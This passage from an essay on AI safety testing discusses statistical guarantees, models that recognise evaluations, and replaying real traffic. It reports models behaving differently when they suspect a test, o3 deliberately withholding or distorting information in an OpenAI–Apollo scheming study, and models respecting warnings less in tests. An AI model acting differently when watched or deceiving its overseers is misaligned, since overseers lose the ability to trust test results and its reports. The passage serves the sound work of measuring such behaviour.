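Even the run may be too small a unit, because repeating one task 43 times reveals little about other tasks, just as repeated responses to one prompt reveal little about other prompts. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) presents Seldonian algorithms that treat the task as the unit. They train on some tasks and limit the probability of returning a policy that is unsafe on new ones, provided the new tasks come from the same distribution. That distribution is hard to specify for an agent that can attempt almost anything its users think of.

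### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In 96% of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a more direct figure from the model's system card, the developer's report on its testing. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

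An invented example shows how large the effect on a safety test could be. A model answers 0.1% of prompts harmfully when it suspects a test and 3% when it doesn't. It suspects a test on 96% of the safety prompts but only 10% of users' prompts:

| | Suspects a test | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety test | 96% | 0.22% |
| Real use | 10% | 2.71% |

The model easily passes a 1% limit, and a larger safety set would only measure the 0.22% more precisely.

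The developer could try to correct the estimate as Shifty does, treating suspicion as the attribute whose share changes. Each prompt that raised no suspicion would count 22.5 times. But the developer would have to know when the model is suspicious, and Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe. The correction would also fail if the unsuspicious responses in the test came from unusually easy prompts.

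In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a joint study with Apollo Research, special training cut the rate at which the o3 model deliberately withheld or distorted information from 13% to 0.4%. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that such behaviour became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the models' reasoning, and less common when they added them. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear once the model is deployed.

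Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI found in November 2026 that all six models they studied respected warnings less often in a test than in similar real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports differences of 10 to 37 percentage points.

A model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to have affected its behavior. Models respected the warnings in 61% of attempts in which they correctly guessed that the test was about doing so, and in 23% of attempts in which they guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. The test cases only approximately matched real ones.

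OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better scores in this test tended to do better in real use. Such a test can therefore help a developer choose between candidates. But the safety test compares the harm rate itself with a limit, so a correct ranking is not enough.

### What real prompts can repair

Prompts from real traffic lack many of the signs that reveal a test, such as invented names or obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response. In the replayed conversations of Williams and colleagues, models identified conversations as tests about as rarely as they did in actual use, and far less often than in traditional tests. Real prompts also make the safety set more similar to what users send.

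OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* replayed past conversations only from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data. It excluded business accounts, the programming tool Codex and conversations with attached files, so the results best describe the remaining traffic. Past traffic also can't contain uses that appear only after a more capable model comes out. The paper notes that the method represents only risks above a certain frequency in current traffic.

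A test of an agent can use a real prompt in an artificial environment. An agent told to tidy a folder needs files to open, and it may notice if the simulated files contradict one another. OpenAI warns that an environment one generation of models found realistic may look artificial to the next, so a method that worked for an earlier model needs to be checked again.

Outside auditors rarely have access to private traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines public collections of conversations as a substitute. Williams and colleagues found that one such collection, WildChat, gave weaker but still informative forecasts. An auditor who ran a Seldonian test on WildChat would have to state that the guarantee covers prompts like those in WildChat, not the product's own traffic.

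The developer can also repeat the test each month after release, on a random sample of that month's conversations. The sample contains the replies users received, so the developer doesn't need to simulate any. To keep the total risk of wrongly clearing the model over a year at 5%, the developer can divide δ by 12. Each monthly test of a 1% limit then needs at least 546 conversations. These tests can detect a change in prompts or behaviour that the original test missed, but only after users have received the harmful answers.
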